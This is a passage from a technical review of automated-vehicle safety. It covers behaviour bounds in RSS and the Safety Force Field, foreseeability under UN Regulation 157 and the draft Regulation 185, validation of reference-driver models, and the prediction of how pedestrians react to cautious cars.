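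Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues choose a lenient limit, under which the car may drive as if a hidden pedestrian will not jump into its path. That may be acceptable beside an empty pavement, but not outside a school. Their model lets the limits vary by place, so designers could choose a stricter one there.

Their limits for visible pedestrians are lenient too. They assume that someone standing in a residential road accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second, then brakes at the same rate. The person moves only 50 centimetres, so the car has to be able to stay at least that far away. This assumes the pedestrian notices the car and stops. A child chasing a ball would keep accelerating and, even at the same rate, would cover a metre in the first second.

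### Safety Force Field and reachable sets

*An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a rival model from the chip maker NVIDIA. Each road user "claims" the space they would need at each moment while braking to a stop. The size of this claim depends on both the firm braking that everyone must apply in an emergency and the hardest braking possible. Before two claims overlap, both road users have to start emergency braking or do something at least as helpful. A lead car can drive on, because slowing down would not help the car behind. Nistér and colleagues report a mathematical proof that nobody collides if everyone follows this rule.

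With the braking figures from the worked example, the Safety Force Field requires a gap of 25 metres, which is the follower's braking distance of 50 metres minus the lead car's 25. This leaves out response time, for which each manufacturer must add its own margin. If the follower adds half a second of acceleration at 2 m/s², the gap is again 40.4 metres. In simple car-following, then, the choice of limits matters more than the choice of model. However, NVIDIA expects the lead car's limit to match the hardest physically feasible braking, while RSS allows a lower figure if it is reasonable.

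RSS and the Safety Force Field differ more in dense traffic. RSS measures distance along the lane and across it separately, and treats a situation as safe if either distance is large enough. When a car edges diagonally into a slow queue, both distances may be too small. Nistér and colleagues argue that a model of this kind cannot allow the manoeuvre, whereas the Safety Force Field can because it considers both directions together. They were promoting their own company's model, but their criticism fits the definitions in RSS. A car that can never join a queue is safe at that moment, but it is not very useful and may block the road behind it.

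With pedestrians, the Safety Force Field can be more cautious than RSS. For someone who isn't paying attention, designers can replace "brake to a stop" with "run in any direction as fast as you can". The car's safety then depends only on people having a top speed. This suits the child with the ball better than RSS's half-metre allowance, but the car has to drive more slowly wherever there are people on foot.

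Designers can also stop assuming that others will help. A reachable set contains every position that a road user could occupy at a given time, within stated limits. Suppose a lead car is travelling at 20 m/s and can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² or brake at up to 8 m/s². After one second, it could be anywhere from 16 to 21 metres further along the road. After two seconds, the range is 24 to 44 metres, and after three it is 25 to 69 metres. If the car can also steer, the set spreads into the neighbouring lanes.

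A car that stays out of everyone's reachable sets will not hit anyone who keeps within the assumed limits. But the sets grow so quickly that on a busy street they soon cover all the available road, and the car has to stop. RSS and the Safety Force Field let the car move more freely by assuming that others will react. For instance, when two cars approach each other head-on in a narrow street, both models assume that both drivers will brake. A predictor that estimates how likely each position is would allow still more movement, but without the guarantee.

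Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, reviewed formal methods, especially those based on reachable sets. They judge that these methods can cover every scenario in a suitably simplified model, while simulations and road tests only sample scenarios. They also rate the models behind formal methods as less realistic than simulations or road tests. These ratings are their own opinions, but the trade-off is plausible, since a model simple enough to prove things about must leave out much of what happens on real roads.

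### When the sensors are wrong

All these calculations start from measurements, but IEEE 2846 does not cover errors in perception or prediction. A developer could therefore satisfy the standard with a car that often fails to detect cyclists. IEEE acknowledges that compliance does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

If the follower in the worked example measures the lead car's speed as 21 m/s instead of 20, it calculates a safe gap of 37.8 metres, which is 2.6 metres too short. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) point out in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that there is always a small probability that a run of readings is badly wrong, so no proof about a real car can be perfect.

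One remedy is to use the pessimistic end of each measurement's range, for example by treating an object as slightly larger and closer than it appears. Nistér and colleagues do this. To guard against outright mistakes, such as failing to detect an object, they also run at least three perception systems and allow only the actions that a majority of them permit.

Weast, who worked at Intel, replies that many sensor errors do not matter. For example, a car that misses an object 50 metres from the road drives the same way as if it had detected it. For the errors that do matter, he proposes two independent sensing systems, one using cameras and the other radar and lidar. He calculates that if each has a dangerous failure once in 10,000 hours, both would fail together only once in 100 million hours. This result depends heavily on the failures being independent. Heavy rain can impair cameras and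 lidar at the same time, which would make the two systems fail together much more often than he calculates.

Weast also argues that a car that brakes for an imaginary object will not cause a crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. This condition is another behaviour bound, applied to the driver behind, and Weast himself notes that many drivers follow too closely. At the empty roundabout, such a driver may run into the suburban car.

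### When someone breaks a limit

Most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than about 9.8 m/s², but Koopman and colleagues list factors that can let a vehicle exceed an assumed limit, including better tyres, upgraded brakes and the driver's leg strength. They conclude that any particular limit may hold most of the time but not always.

RSS offers some protection when another driver misbehaves. Its rule about avoiding crashes requires the car to brake harder or swerve if it can do so without causing another accident. In the worked example, the car would brake at 4.7 m/s² instead of 4. Nistér and colleagues are more wary of improvised manoeuvres, which might not work and could endanger other people nearby, but their model permits a swerve that reduces the overlap between claims.

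Supporters of RSS also answer in terms of responsibility. Hasuo describes the rules as a contract under which each road user may rely on the others. If a comet stopped the lead car dead, nobody would blame the follower for hitting it. If somebody caused a crash by breaking the contract, the rules could be used to identify that person. This is useful to courts and insurers, but a safety case is about harm, which is just as severe when another driver is at fault. The makers still need to know how often people break the limits and how severe the resulting crashes are.

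In one kind of crash, the contract doesn't clearly establish who is responsible. Suppose the lead car swerves at the last moment around a stationary car it had hidden from view. The follower is 40.4 metres back, as RSS requires, but at its promised braking of 4 m/s² it needs 65.4 metres to stop. Ignoring the length of the lead car, it would hit the stationary car at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. At 8 m/s² it would stop just in time. RSS lets the follower assume that the lead driver is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front. The lead driver broke that rule but wasn't in the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that responsibility is unclear. They reject the more cautious alternative of always leaving enough room to stop for a hidden obstacle, because it would require gaps of about 45 metres at 30 m/s, even with brakes capable of 10 m/s², and motorway drivers commonly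 leave much less.

### Rare combinations

Limits that may look reasonable individually can still fail in combination. Koopman and colleagues explain that slopes, bends, worn tyres and overheated brakes all reduce a car's stopping ability, and several can occur together. If a wet downhill bend cuts the following car's braking from 4 to 2 m/s² while the lead car can still brake at 8 m/s², the safe gap increases from 40.4 to 95.5 metres. The shorter gap would be dangerous on that bend, but a car that always kept the longer one would be nearly useless on a dry, flat road.

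Koopman and colleagues also found a case in which the original RSS formula gives the wrong gap. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s, and the follower can brake at 8 m/s² but the lead vehicle, a loaded lorry, at no more than 4 m/s². The follower needs less distance to stop, so the formula gives a safe gap of zero. But the follower gains on the lorry while responding and briefly afterwards. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, it needs a gap of about 1.9 metres to avoid hitting the lorry before both have stopped. The researchers' corrected formula checks for such collisions. The correction is small, but the error shows that engineers can go wrong by applying a valid proof to vehicles outside its assumptions.

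Testing can expose some bad combinations. IEEE's overview suggests using the limits to generate simulated tests that vary speed, acceleration, heading and response time together, leaving out physically impossible combinations. These tests stay within the limits, so they won't show what happens when two limits are broken at once.

To handle changing road conditions, Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the ODD into many small parts, which they call micro-ODDs. "Dry and flat" could be one and "wet and downhill" another, each with its own limits and proof. The car could then keep a 40-metre gap on the dry, flat road and a 95-metre gap on the wet hill. The car might still fail to recognise which micro-ODD it is in. A patch of black ice halfway through an emergency stop could put it in a different one when it is too late to increase the gap.

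## Deciding which behaviour is reasonable to foresee

Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, an active system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The maker is therefore not responsible for a collision that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, or for a foreseeable one that could not be prevented.

Engineers have tried to quantify which behaviour is reasonable to foresee in two ways. One is to record traffic and exclude behaviour that occurs less often than a chosen rate. The other is to ask whether a competent and careful human driver would have avoided a given crash.

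### Limits taken from recorded traffic

The simplest method is to watch a road for a while and take the most extreme behaviour as the limit. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, did this for the quantities that IEEE 2846 names. They used almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen with a speed limit of 50 km/h. It shows 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. A script treated each car in turn as the automated one, picked out the moments that matched four of the standard's situations, and stored how everyone nearby moved. The largest stored value became the limit. Some of the results were:

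| Behaviour | Cases | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest braking by a vehicle ahead | 328 | 2.0 m/s² |
| Hardest braking by a cyclist ahead | 132 | 2.5 m/s² |
| Highest forward speed of a crossing pedestrian | 1,464 | 8.2 m/s |
| Highest forward speed of a crossing cyclist | 173 | 13.1 m/s |
| Highest sideways speed of a cyclist alongside | 73 | 0.0 m/s |

Some of these limits would be dangerous in a real car. If the suburban car used the first one, along with the response time, acceleration and braking from the earlier car-following example, it could drive 1.5 metres behind another car at 50 km/h. Most drivers can brake four times as hard as 2 m/s², but apparently nobody in the matching cases needed to. The last row implies that cyclists never swerve towards a car beside them. The pedestrian at 8.2 m/s could be a sprinter or a tracking error, and the maximum alone isn't enough to tell which.

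Even with perfect measurements, a recorded maximum is a weak limit. If the next encounter with a vehicle ahead is like the 328 recorded ones, there is a 1 in 329 chance that it will exceed that maximum. A busy car could have 329 such encounters in a few days.

De Gelder and Op den Camp (2022), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, first choose how rare a situation must be to fall outside what is reasonably foreseeable, then derive the limit from that frequency. They sort the traffic in the system's operational design domain (ODD) into types of scenario, such as cut-ins, and count how often each type occurs per hour of driving. They then fit a probability distribution to the details, such as how hard the lead vehicle brakes. They set the limit so that a car's chance of encountering a value beyond it in an hour of driving is below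 the chosen level.

They tried this with 63 hours of driving data and a threshold of 1% per hour. At that threshold, a developer would not need to plan for a lead vehicle that brakes harder than 5.47 m/s², a cut-in closer than 0.81 metres, or an approach to a stationary vehicle at 38.6 m/s (139 km/h) or more.

A chance of 1% per hour means about one such event in 100 hours. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day would meet about 100 such events a day for each type of scenario. De Gelder and Op den Camp accept that a much lower threshold might suit a large fleet. They chose 1% because they had only 63 hours of data.

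### Why the rare end is poorly known

Even for a 1% threshold, 63 hours of data is not much. An event that happens once in 100 hours will probably not appear in the data, so the limit comes from the fitted curve. De Gelder and Op den Camp used kernel density estimation, which avoids assuming an overall shape for the distribution by placing a small smooth bump on every observation and adding the bumps together. Beyond the most extreme observation, however, the curve is only the edge of the last few bumps, and its shape depends on a choice by the analyst.

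An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose both curves put the rate at which a lead car brakes harder than 5.47 m/s² at once in 100 hours. Harder braking then becomes ten times rarer with every extra 0.5 m/s² on the thin-tailed curve, and with every extra 1 m/s² on the fat-tailed curve. The table gives the limit for three cut-offs, with the safe gap at 72 km/h from the earlier Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) example.

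| Cut-off | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 hours | 5.5 m/s², gap 28.8 m | 5.5 m/s², gap 28.8 m |
| Once in 10,000 hours | 6.5 m/s², gap 34.5 m | 7.5 m/s², gap 38.6 m |
| Once in 1 million hours | 7.5 m/s², gap 38.6 m | 9.5 m/s², gap 44.3 m |

Sixty-three hours of traffic data are not enough to show which curve is right. Recording ten examples of an event that occurs once in a million hours would take about 10 million hours of driving. Rare events may also have different causes from common ones. Most hard braking in ordinary traffic is a response to a queue or a traffic light, so records of it contain little information about how a driver brakes on seeing a deer.

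Tyres and brakes roughly limit how hard a vehicle can brake, so designers can plan for the hardest possible braking without traffic statistics. Regulation 157 from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the vehicle rules, requires the system to avoid hitting a lead vehicle that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in and left too short a gap. Planning for the physical limit works less well for pedestrians who might step off the kerb, because a suburban car that allowed for every movement they could physically make would have to slow almost to a standstill.

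De Gelder and Op den Camp also wanted to measure what is preventable, so they simulated a driver in scenarios drawn from their fitted distributions. The simulated driver crashed in about one in 4,100 cases of a lead vehicle braking and one in 310 cut-ins. The second figure looks much too high. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024), a later study of drone recordings from German motorways, found no crashes or near-collisions in 2,992 cut-ins, whereas a rate of one in 310 would predict nine or ten crashes. The two datasets differ, but the more likely explanation is that the simulated driver, the tail of the fitted distribution or both were wrong. De Gelder and Op den Camp had warned in 2022 that the result depends strongly on the choice of driver model.

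### The competent and careful driver

Regulation 157 has its own model of a competent and careful driver. The main example is a cut-in, where a slower vehicle moves from the next lane into the space ahead of the automated vehicle.

The model driver ignores the other vehicle while its centre stays within 37.5 cm of the middle of its lane, because drivers normally wander that much. Once the vehicle moves further than that, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s². The driver brakes only if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is below two seconds.

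Suppose an automated car is travelling at 100 km/h when a car at 64 km/h starts to cut in. The closing speed is 10 m/s. If the model driver were at the wheel, the gap would shrink as follows:

| Stage | Duration | Gap used |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the risk | 0.4 s | 4.0 m |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 7.5 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.6 s | 5.5 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 1.0 s | 3.9 m |
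| Total | 2.8 s | about 21 m |

The model driver avoids the collision if the gap is more than 21 metres when the other car leaves its normal wandering zone. The regulation's guidance classes the collision as preventable above that distance and unpreventable below it.

The regulation also contains a formula that applies directly to the automated car. The car must avoid the collision if

time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s.

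The formula describes a vehicle that responds in 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the right-hand side is 0.83 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds, so the automated car must avoid a collision in any cut-in that leaves more than 11.8 metres. The measurement is taken when the intruding car's front tyre is 30 cm over the lane marking, which is later than in the driver model. The formula applies only if the intruder holds a steady speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. Otherwise, the system must do at least as well as a competent and careful driver, and the maker may use the driver model as guidance.

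The other car's sideways speed determines which of the two tests is stricter. Suppose its tyre travels 80 cm between the point where the model driver notices the cut-in and the point where the formula applies. At 1.6 m/s this takes half a second, during which the gap shrinks by 5 metres. The formula then covers any cut-in that started with a gap of more than 16.8 metres, so it is stricter than the driver model, which covers only those that started above 21 metres. At 0.5 m/s, the formula covers only cut-ins that started with a gap of more than 27.8 metres, so the driver model is stricter.

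Regulation 157 sets a few other limits on what the car must foresee. When travelling at up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h (1.4 m/s), which is slower than the fastest walkers in the laboratory study behind IEEE's review. The regulation sets no such firm requirement for faster pedestrians. The car must make more allowance for speeding drivers. Before a routine lane change, it must allow for an unseen vehicle just beyond the range of its rear sensors, travelling at 30 km/h over the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower.

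### Two other model drivers

The regulation also offers an alternative model, the Fuzzy Safety Model. Its driver anticipates trouble and brakes in proportion to the risk. The name comes from fuzzy logic, in which a situation can be partly unsafe, on a scale from 0 to 1.

This driver first works out how long it would take to get completely past the other car, and adds a tenth of a second. If the other car, at its present sideways speed, would drift across the space between the two cars in less time than that, the driver checks the gap ahead. With the regulation's values and the same speeds of 100 and 64 km/h, the driver starts to brake gently when the gap is below about 99 metres. Braking reaches a comfortable 4 m/s² at about 65 metres and becomes harder below 20 metres, up to 6 m/s².

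Suppose the slower car is 60 metres ahead in the next lane, each car is 4.5 metres long, and they are 1.7 metres apart sideways. Passing would take 6.9 seconds, so the drift counts as a risk only if it would close the sideways gap in less than 7 seconds. A drift of 25 cm per second is fast enough. The Fuzzy Safety Model would brake at 4 m/s² for a car that may only be wandering in its own lane, while the other model driver would do nothing.

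Waymo, the robotaxi company, uses a reference driver called NIEON, who is not impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. NIEON's response time depends on how quickly a situation stops matching what the driver expected, so it responds faster to a sudden swerve than to a slow drift. Drivers who are always attentive are rare, which makes NIEON a more demanding benchmark than the average motorist. But Waymo both designed the benchmark and uses it to assess its own cars, so outside tests would be valuable.

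### Trying the models on real near-crashes

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) report in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* that the regulation gives no reasons for the values in its first driver model. They tested both of the regulation's models on 38 cut-ins from a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. Each was a near-crash in which the real driver braked in time. They reconstructed each event and replaced the driver's braking with each model's response. With no response, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

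| | Competent and careful driver | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which the model braked | 34 | 38 |
| Braked later than the real driver | 27 | 10 |
| Median difference from the real driver | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The "competent and careful" model therefore crashed in three events where ordinary drivers had not. In all three, the other car moved sideways quickly. The model waits for the car to leave its wandering zone and then takes the same time to react however urgent the situation looks, whereas a real driver reacts faster when a car moves quickly across the lane.

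The Fuzzy Safety Model has the opposite problem. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the real driver did, and in one it reacted to a vehicle two lanes away. Early braking avoided every crash, but Olleja and colleagues point out that it can distort the benchmark. Suppose a car wobbles slightly in its lane and cuts in sharply two seconds later. A model that brakes at the wobble will avoid the crash, so the regulator will classify the crash as preventable, even though no human would have braked that early.

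The sample was small, and two-thirds of the drivers were under 35. It left out events in which the driver was distracted or swerved instead of braking, as well as the few crashes. Olleja and colleagues think that their drivers were about average or slightly worse. If so, a model of a truly careful driver should have braked earlier than they did. The evidence against the first model is fairly strong for fast cut-ins, but the study did not test the other situations that the regulation covers.

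The results also depend on how the tester describes the scenario. Regulation 157 reduces a cut-in to a few numbers and has the intruding car hold a constant speed, whereas a real driver may brake while changing lanes. In 2024, De Gelder and Op den Camp tested the effect of such simplifications on 362 cut-ins, 482 cases of a lead vehicle braking and 819 cut-outs, in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one. They replayed each at ten different starting gaps, once as recorded and again in several simplified forms, with four driver models. They found that the choice of description significantly changed which runs failed, and that some alternatives matched the recorded traffic better than the regulation's version. A maker could therefore use an approved driver model and still misclassify a crash because the simulation left out the intruding car's braking.

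### ISO 34502 and the new UN regulation

ISO 34502, a 2022 standard for testing automated vehicles with scenarios, also combines foreseeability with the benchmark of a competent and careful driver. It describes how to find reasonably foreseeable scenarios and check that the system avoids the collisions such a driver could prevent. The standard is guidance, so it binds a developer only where a regulator or a contract requires it. European Commission guidance on approving automated vehicles by exemption applies nearly the same test to accidents.

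The new UN regulation on automated driving applies to far more than motorway lane keeping, too much for any short list of scenarios to cover. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it relies more on the maker's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. It keeps the human benchmark, but in a looser form. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes the required safety as at least that of a competent and careful human driver, understood as a general concept. Under this guidance, makers should explain how they define this driver. They may use a simulated reference driver, a comparison based on behaviour, or a combination of approaches, none of which is presumed to be better.

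Given the problems with Regulation 157's models, this flexibility has a clear advantage, because a regulator does not have to write a faulty driver model into law. But two manufacturers can submit safety cases with different driver models, and an approval authority has to judge whether the driver in each is careful enough. That is hard without the kind of validation Olleja and colleagues carried out.

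As of December 2026, the regulation is not yet in force. After the vote in June, the United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. It will take effect six months after that date unless more than a fifth of them object by then. Parties to a separate treaty established a parallel Global Technical Regulation on 24 June. Twelve voted for it, including the United States, China and the European Union, and three abstained (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The guidance could follow in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs also lists at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

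The negotiators have not fully settled whose behaviour a maker must foresee. In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with animals, proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether the new definition would require a car to respond to insects. The negotiators postponed the decision.

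### Whether a human yardstick excuses too much

An automated car can watch in all directions and start to brake sooner than a person. If its makers need only match a human driver, they may leave out of their analysis collisions the car could have avoided. In Regulation 157, UNECE expects that automated systems may be able to prevent some collisions that count as unpreventable by human standards.

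The cut-in example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the other car moves sideways at 1.6 m/s, and the gap is 15 metres when it leaves its wandering zone. The model driver brakes too late and hits the other car at a closing speed of about 33 km/h. The regulation's formula does not require the system to avoid this crash, because only 10 metres remain when the other car's tyre crosses the line. But a system that started its 0.35-second response as soon as the other car left its wandering zone would need 11.8 metres, and would avoid the crash with 3 metres to spare. The regulation still requires the system to brake, but the maker meets the standard even if its car hits the other vehicle.

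Comparison with a reference driver can also misclassify a preventable crash as unpreventable if the simulation starts too late. In the earlier example, a child runs out from behind a parked van and reaches the car's path in under 0.4 seconds. A driver who needs 1.15 seconds to judge the risk and start braking cannot respond in time, whatever the car's speed, so a simulation that begins when the child appears would classify the collision as unpreventable. A careful driver would have slowed down or moved further out before reaching the van. Much of careful driving happens before there is an emergency, but both of Regulation 157's models begin once another vehicle has become a threat.

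A human benchmark is still worth keeping because courts and the public understand it, and it does not change whenever a company releases a better sensor. A benchmark based on the best possible machine could also reward cars that brake at every slight movement nearby, which would endanger the people behind them. These reasons support using the human driver as a minimum, but they do not justify leaving crashes that a human might also have had out of the safety case, because those crashes add to the total risk too. If an easy change, such as passing parked vans more slowly, would avoid one of them, the fact that a human might also have crashed is a poor reason not to make it.

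### Different places, different norms

Limits based on data from one place can be wrong for another. On the Aachen campus, Certad and colleagues recorded only three cases of a pedestrian walking along the road ahead of a car, because the campus has a wide pavement. On a country lane without a pavement, this would be ordinary. De Gelder and Op den Camp's method requires data that match the system's ODD, since otherwise both the frequencies and the limits may be wrong.

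The same difficulty arises with reference drivers. Olleja and colleagues tested a European rule on American drivers, who have more crashes overall, and note that crash rates and roads also vary within Europe. Under the proposed guidance for the new UN regulation, makers should account for national differences when they define a competent and careful driver, and carefully choose which population of drivers to compare with.

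Local data can show how often drivers in a city squeeze into small gaps, but how well the car should respond is a matter of policy. When the makers take the suburban car to a new city, they should count the cut-ins again so that the car expects what drivers there do. They should not accept a worse reference driver because the local driving is worse. If local drivers often follow too closely, a reference driver based on their average behaviour would let the car do so too, in the place where sudden cut-ins make a short gap most dangerous.

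## Predicting people who react to the machine

Engineers choose behaviour bounds and reference drivers before the suburban car sets off. While driving, the car forecasts what each person nearby will do in the next few seconds and uses the forecasts to decide whether to slow down, wait or pull out. Forecasting is hard partly because people watch the car and respond to it. A pedestrian who sees it slow down may step out, and one who has seen many such cars stop may step out without looking.

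### A pedestrian at the kerb

Many forecasting methods treat people as noisily rational, meaning that they usually do what is best for them but sometimes do not. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, use a common version in which an action becomes exponentially more likely as its value to the person rises:

chance of an action = e^(β × its value) / the sum of e^(β × value) over all available actions.

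The parameter β describes how rational the person seems. If β is zero, every action is equally likely, and if it is very large, the person almost always picks the best one.

Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb values crossing now at −1 and waiting at 0. The car considers two possibilities, that β is 2 (with probability 0.9) or 0.1 (with probability 0.1). If β is 2, the chance of crossing is e^(−2) / (e^(−2) + 1), or 0.119. If β is 0.1, it is 0.475. The car weights these two figures by their probabilities to get its forecast, and revises the weights when the pedestrian steps off the kerb:

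| | Weight on β = 2 | Weight on β = 0.1 | Forecast chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any step | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.155 |
| After one step | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.228 |
| After two steps | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.346 |

The car revises the weights using Bayes' rule. It multiplies each weight by the probability of the step under its value of β, which yields 0.107 and 0.048, then divides both by their total so that they add up to one. The low value of β gains weight because the step was more probable under it.

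However far the pedestrian walks, this forecast cannot exceed 0.475. The car would still rate waiting as more likely when the person was halfway across. The forecast wrongly assumes that this pedestrian prefers to wait, and lowering β only makes it depend less on that assumption. To predict the crossing, it would also need to include the possibility that the pedestrian is in a hurry and values crossing more than waiting.

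For this reason, Fisac and colleagues treat β as a measure of confidence in the model, however rational the person actually is. They demonstrated this with a small drone flying around someone walking to a known destination. When the person steps around a coffee spill that the drone doesn't know about, β falls and the forecast spreads over a wider area, so the drone keeps further away. In the related method from *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022), designers set the lowest β by how wide a range of behaviour they want to guard against when confidence is low.

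Whether an update changes what the machine does depends on how much risk its designers accept. Fisac and colleagues' drone rejects any plan with more than a 1% chance of collision. If the suburban car's plan would make it hit the pedestrian whenever they crossed, a 1% limit would rule the plan out whether the chance of crossing was 15% or 23%, so the car would have to slow down before the first step.

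### Guarding against a wrong model

A reachable set that includes everything a person could physically do needs no model of their intentions, but it soon covers the whole road. In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) include only the positions a person could reach through likely actions. At each moment, their method separates likely actions from unlikely ones using a threshold the designers choose, and treats all the likely ones as equally possible. It also tracks how each action would change the robot's beliefs, since those beliefs determine which actions count as likely next.

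With a threshold of 10%, the suburban car would include crossing in its set from the start. It would do so even if its designers had wrongly given β = 2 a weight of 0.99, because the forecast would still be 12%. With a threshold of 20%, the car would leave crossing out until the pedestrian had stepped off the kerb. The method therefore reduces the harm from a wrong prior, but the threshold becomes an assumption that the designers have to defend in the safety case.

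*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) accounts for the fact that the car will learn more as it approaches. Suppose the car can't yet tell whether someone crossing is a pedestrian, who moves at up to 2 m/s, or a Segway rider, who can reach 8 m/s. A planner that ignores future learning has to leave room for both throughout the encounter, while one that factors in finding out within a second or two can keep the car moving and still keep a way to avoid either.

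To plan this way, Hu and colleagues imagine an opponent who tries to cause a crash and may hide what they are. In one simulation, the opponent alternates between moves typical of a pedestrian and of a Segway rider. The car steers left, which draws the opponent into a move that only a pedestrian could make, and then passes safely in front of them.

The method depends on what Hu and colleagues call the inference hypothesis. This assumes that people will not do something only one type of person would do unless the car already gives that type at least a minimum probability, so the car must have evidence of a danger before it arises. In a simple version of the crossing, with the minimum set at 20%, the planner had no failures in 1,000 simulated trials and took 4.7 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 seconds for a planner that always guarded against both types. When people acted as types the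 car considered as little as 5% likely, the first planner failed in 3.3% of trials.

A more realistic version, also with 1,000 trials for each kind of opponent, required an approximate solution found by machine learning. The table gives the share of trials in which the car hit the person or left the road:

| Planner | Hostile opponent, hypothesis holds | Hostile opponent, hypothesis broken | Noisily rational person |
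|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the likeliest type | 40.7% | 62.5% | 10.3% |
| Ignores unlikely types | 31.2% | 51.3% | 6.0% |
| Guards against every type | 22.3% | 8.1% | 5.2% |
| Deception Game | 5.7% | 36.4% | 0.5% |

The cautious planner in the third row crashed or ran out of time in more than half of the trials with the noisily rational person and in over 80% of the others. The Deception Game planner did much better with ordinary people, but its failure rate rose sixfold when the hostile opponent violated the hypothesis. A child who runs out from behind a parked van also violates it, because the car has no earlier observations of the child. The car still needs fixed worst-case bounds for such cases. Hu and colleagues also warn that their guarantee doesn't extend to the approximate solution, as the 5.7% confirms.

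### The freezing robot problem

In the freezing robot problem, as *Frozone* (2020) describes it, a robot stops or moves uselessly back and forth because its collision-avoidance software finds that every possible movement might lead to a collision. Cautious prediction with reachable sets can cause this, because the sets grow over time. If the suburban car allows for every pedestrian to walk at 1.8 m/s in any direction, the sets of two people standing seven metres apart meet within two seconds and leave no gap between them.

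*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats an argument from earlier research that a robot can freeze in a crowd even with exact predictions of each person's path, unless it also models cooperation. People in a crowd make room for someone who starts to move through it. A robot that treats their paths as fixed finds no gap and stays where it is, so nobody has a reason to make room.

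Fisac and colleagues' drone has this weakness because its model assumes that people do not react to the drone. The assumption does little harm over short periods. Gill, Pisu and colleagues argue in *Behavior Identification and Prediction for a Probabilistic Risk Framework* (2019) that a forecast can ignore reactions for about one to two seconds, roughly the time a human takes to respond. Emergency braking falls within that period, but pulling out into a queue of traffic usually takes longer.

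### Playing chicken with a cautious car

Reactions are also hard to model because people may learn to take advantage of the car. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses crossing the road as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both lose badly if neither does. A human driver might be distracted or aggressive, so pedestrians usually wait. If they know that an automated car will always stop, they can walk out safely. In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball imagines a future in which children play basketball on residential streets and everyone who steps out delays the cars.

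In theory, even a tiny risk that the car won't stop is enough to keep pedestrians on the kerb. Suppose waiting takes 5 seconds, and being hit is as bad as losing a million seconds, or about 12 days. If the car fails to stop with probability p, a pedestrian who steps out loses an average of p × 1,000,000 seconds, so waiting is better whenever p is above 1 in 200,000. But nobody can tell a risk that small from zero by watching cars, so what pedestrians believe about the car may affect their choice more than how it really behaves.

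Sequential chicken turns this game into a series of decisions. The pedestrian and the car approach the same point along lines divided into squares, and on each turn they simultaneously choose whether to advance one square or two. Each loses time by slowing down, but both incur a much larger penalty if they arrive together. In the solution, each side becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but neither is certain to. The car therefore keeps a small chance of not giving way, which gives the pedestrian a reason to yield.

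*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) tested the model with a real vehicle and 27 people, who each crossed its path 20 times. For safety, Soni and Fox limited the vehicle to 0.2 m/s and had participants walk in small steps, one per floor tile. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the recorded conflicts. They yielded more often as they and the vehicle got closer to each other, which matched the model well except in the last metre, where people nearly always yielded but the model predicts yielding about half the time.

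In the best fit, the penalty for arriving together was only 3 seconds. Taken literally, this means a pedestrian would accept a certain collision to save 5 seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that the figure reflects the discomfort of a near miss with a very slow vehicle that a safety operator could stop, so a developer can't use it to predict behaviour in traffic. The operator had to make three emergency stops, and the participants involved all said they had deliberately tested the operator and would have been less aggressive without that protection. This is a small example of the behaviour Millard-Ball predicts.

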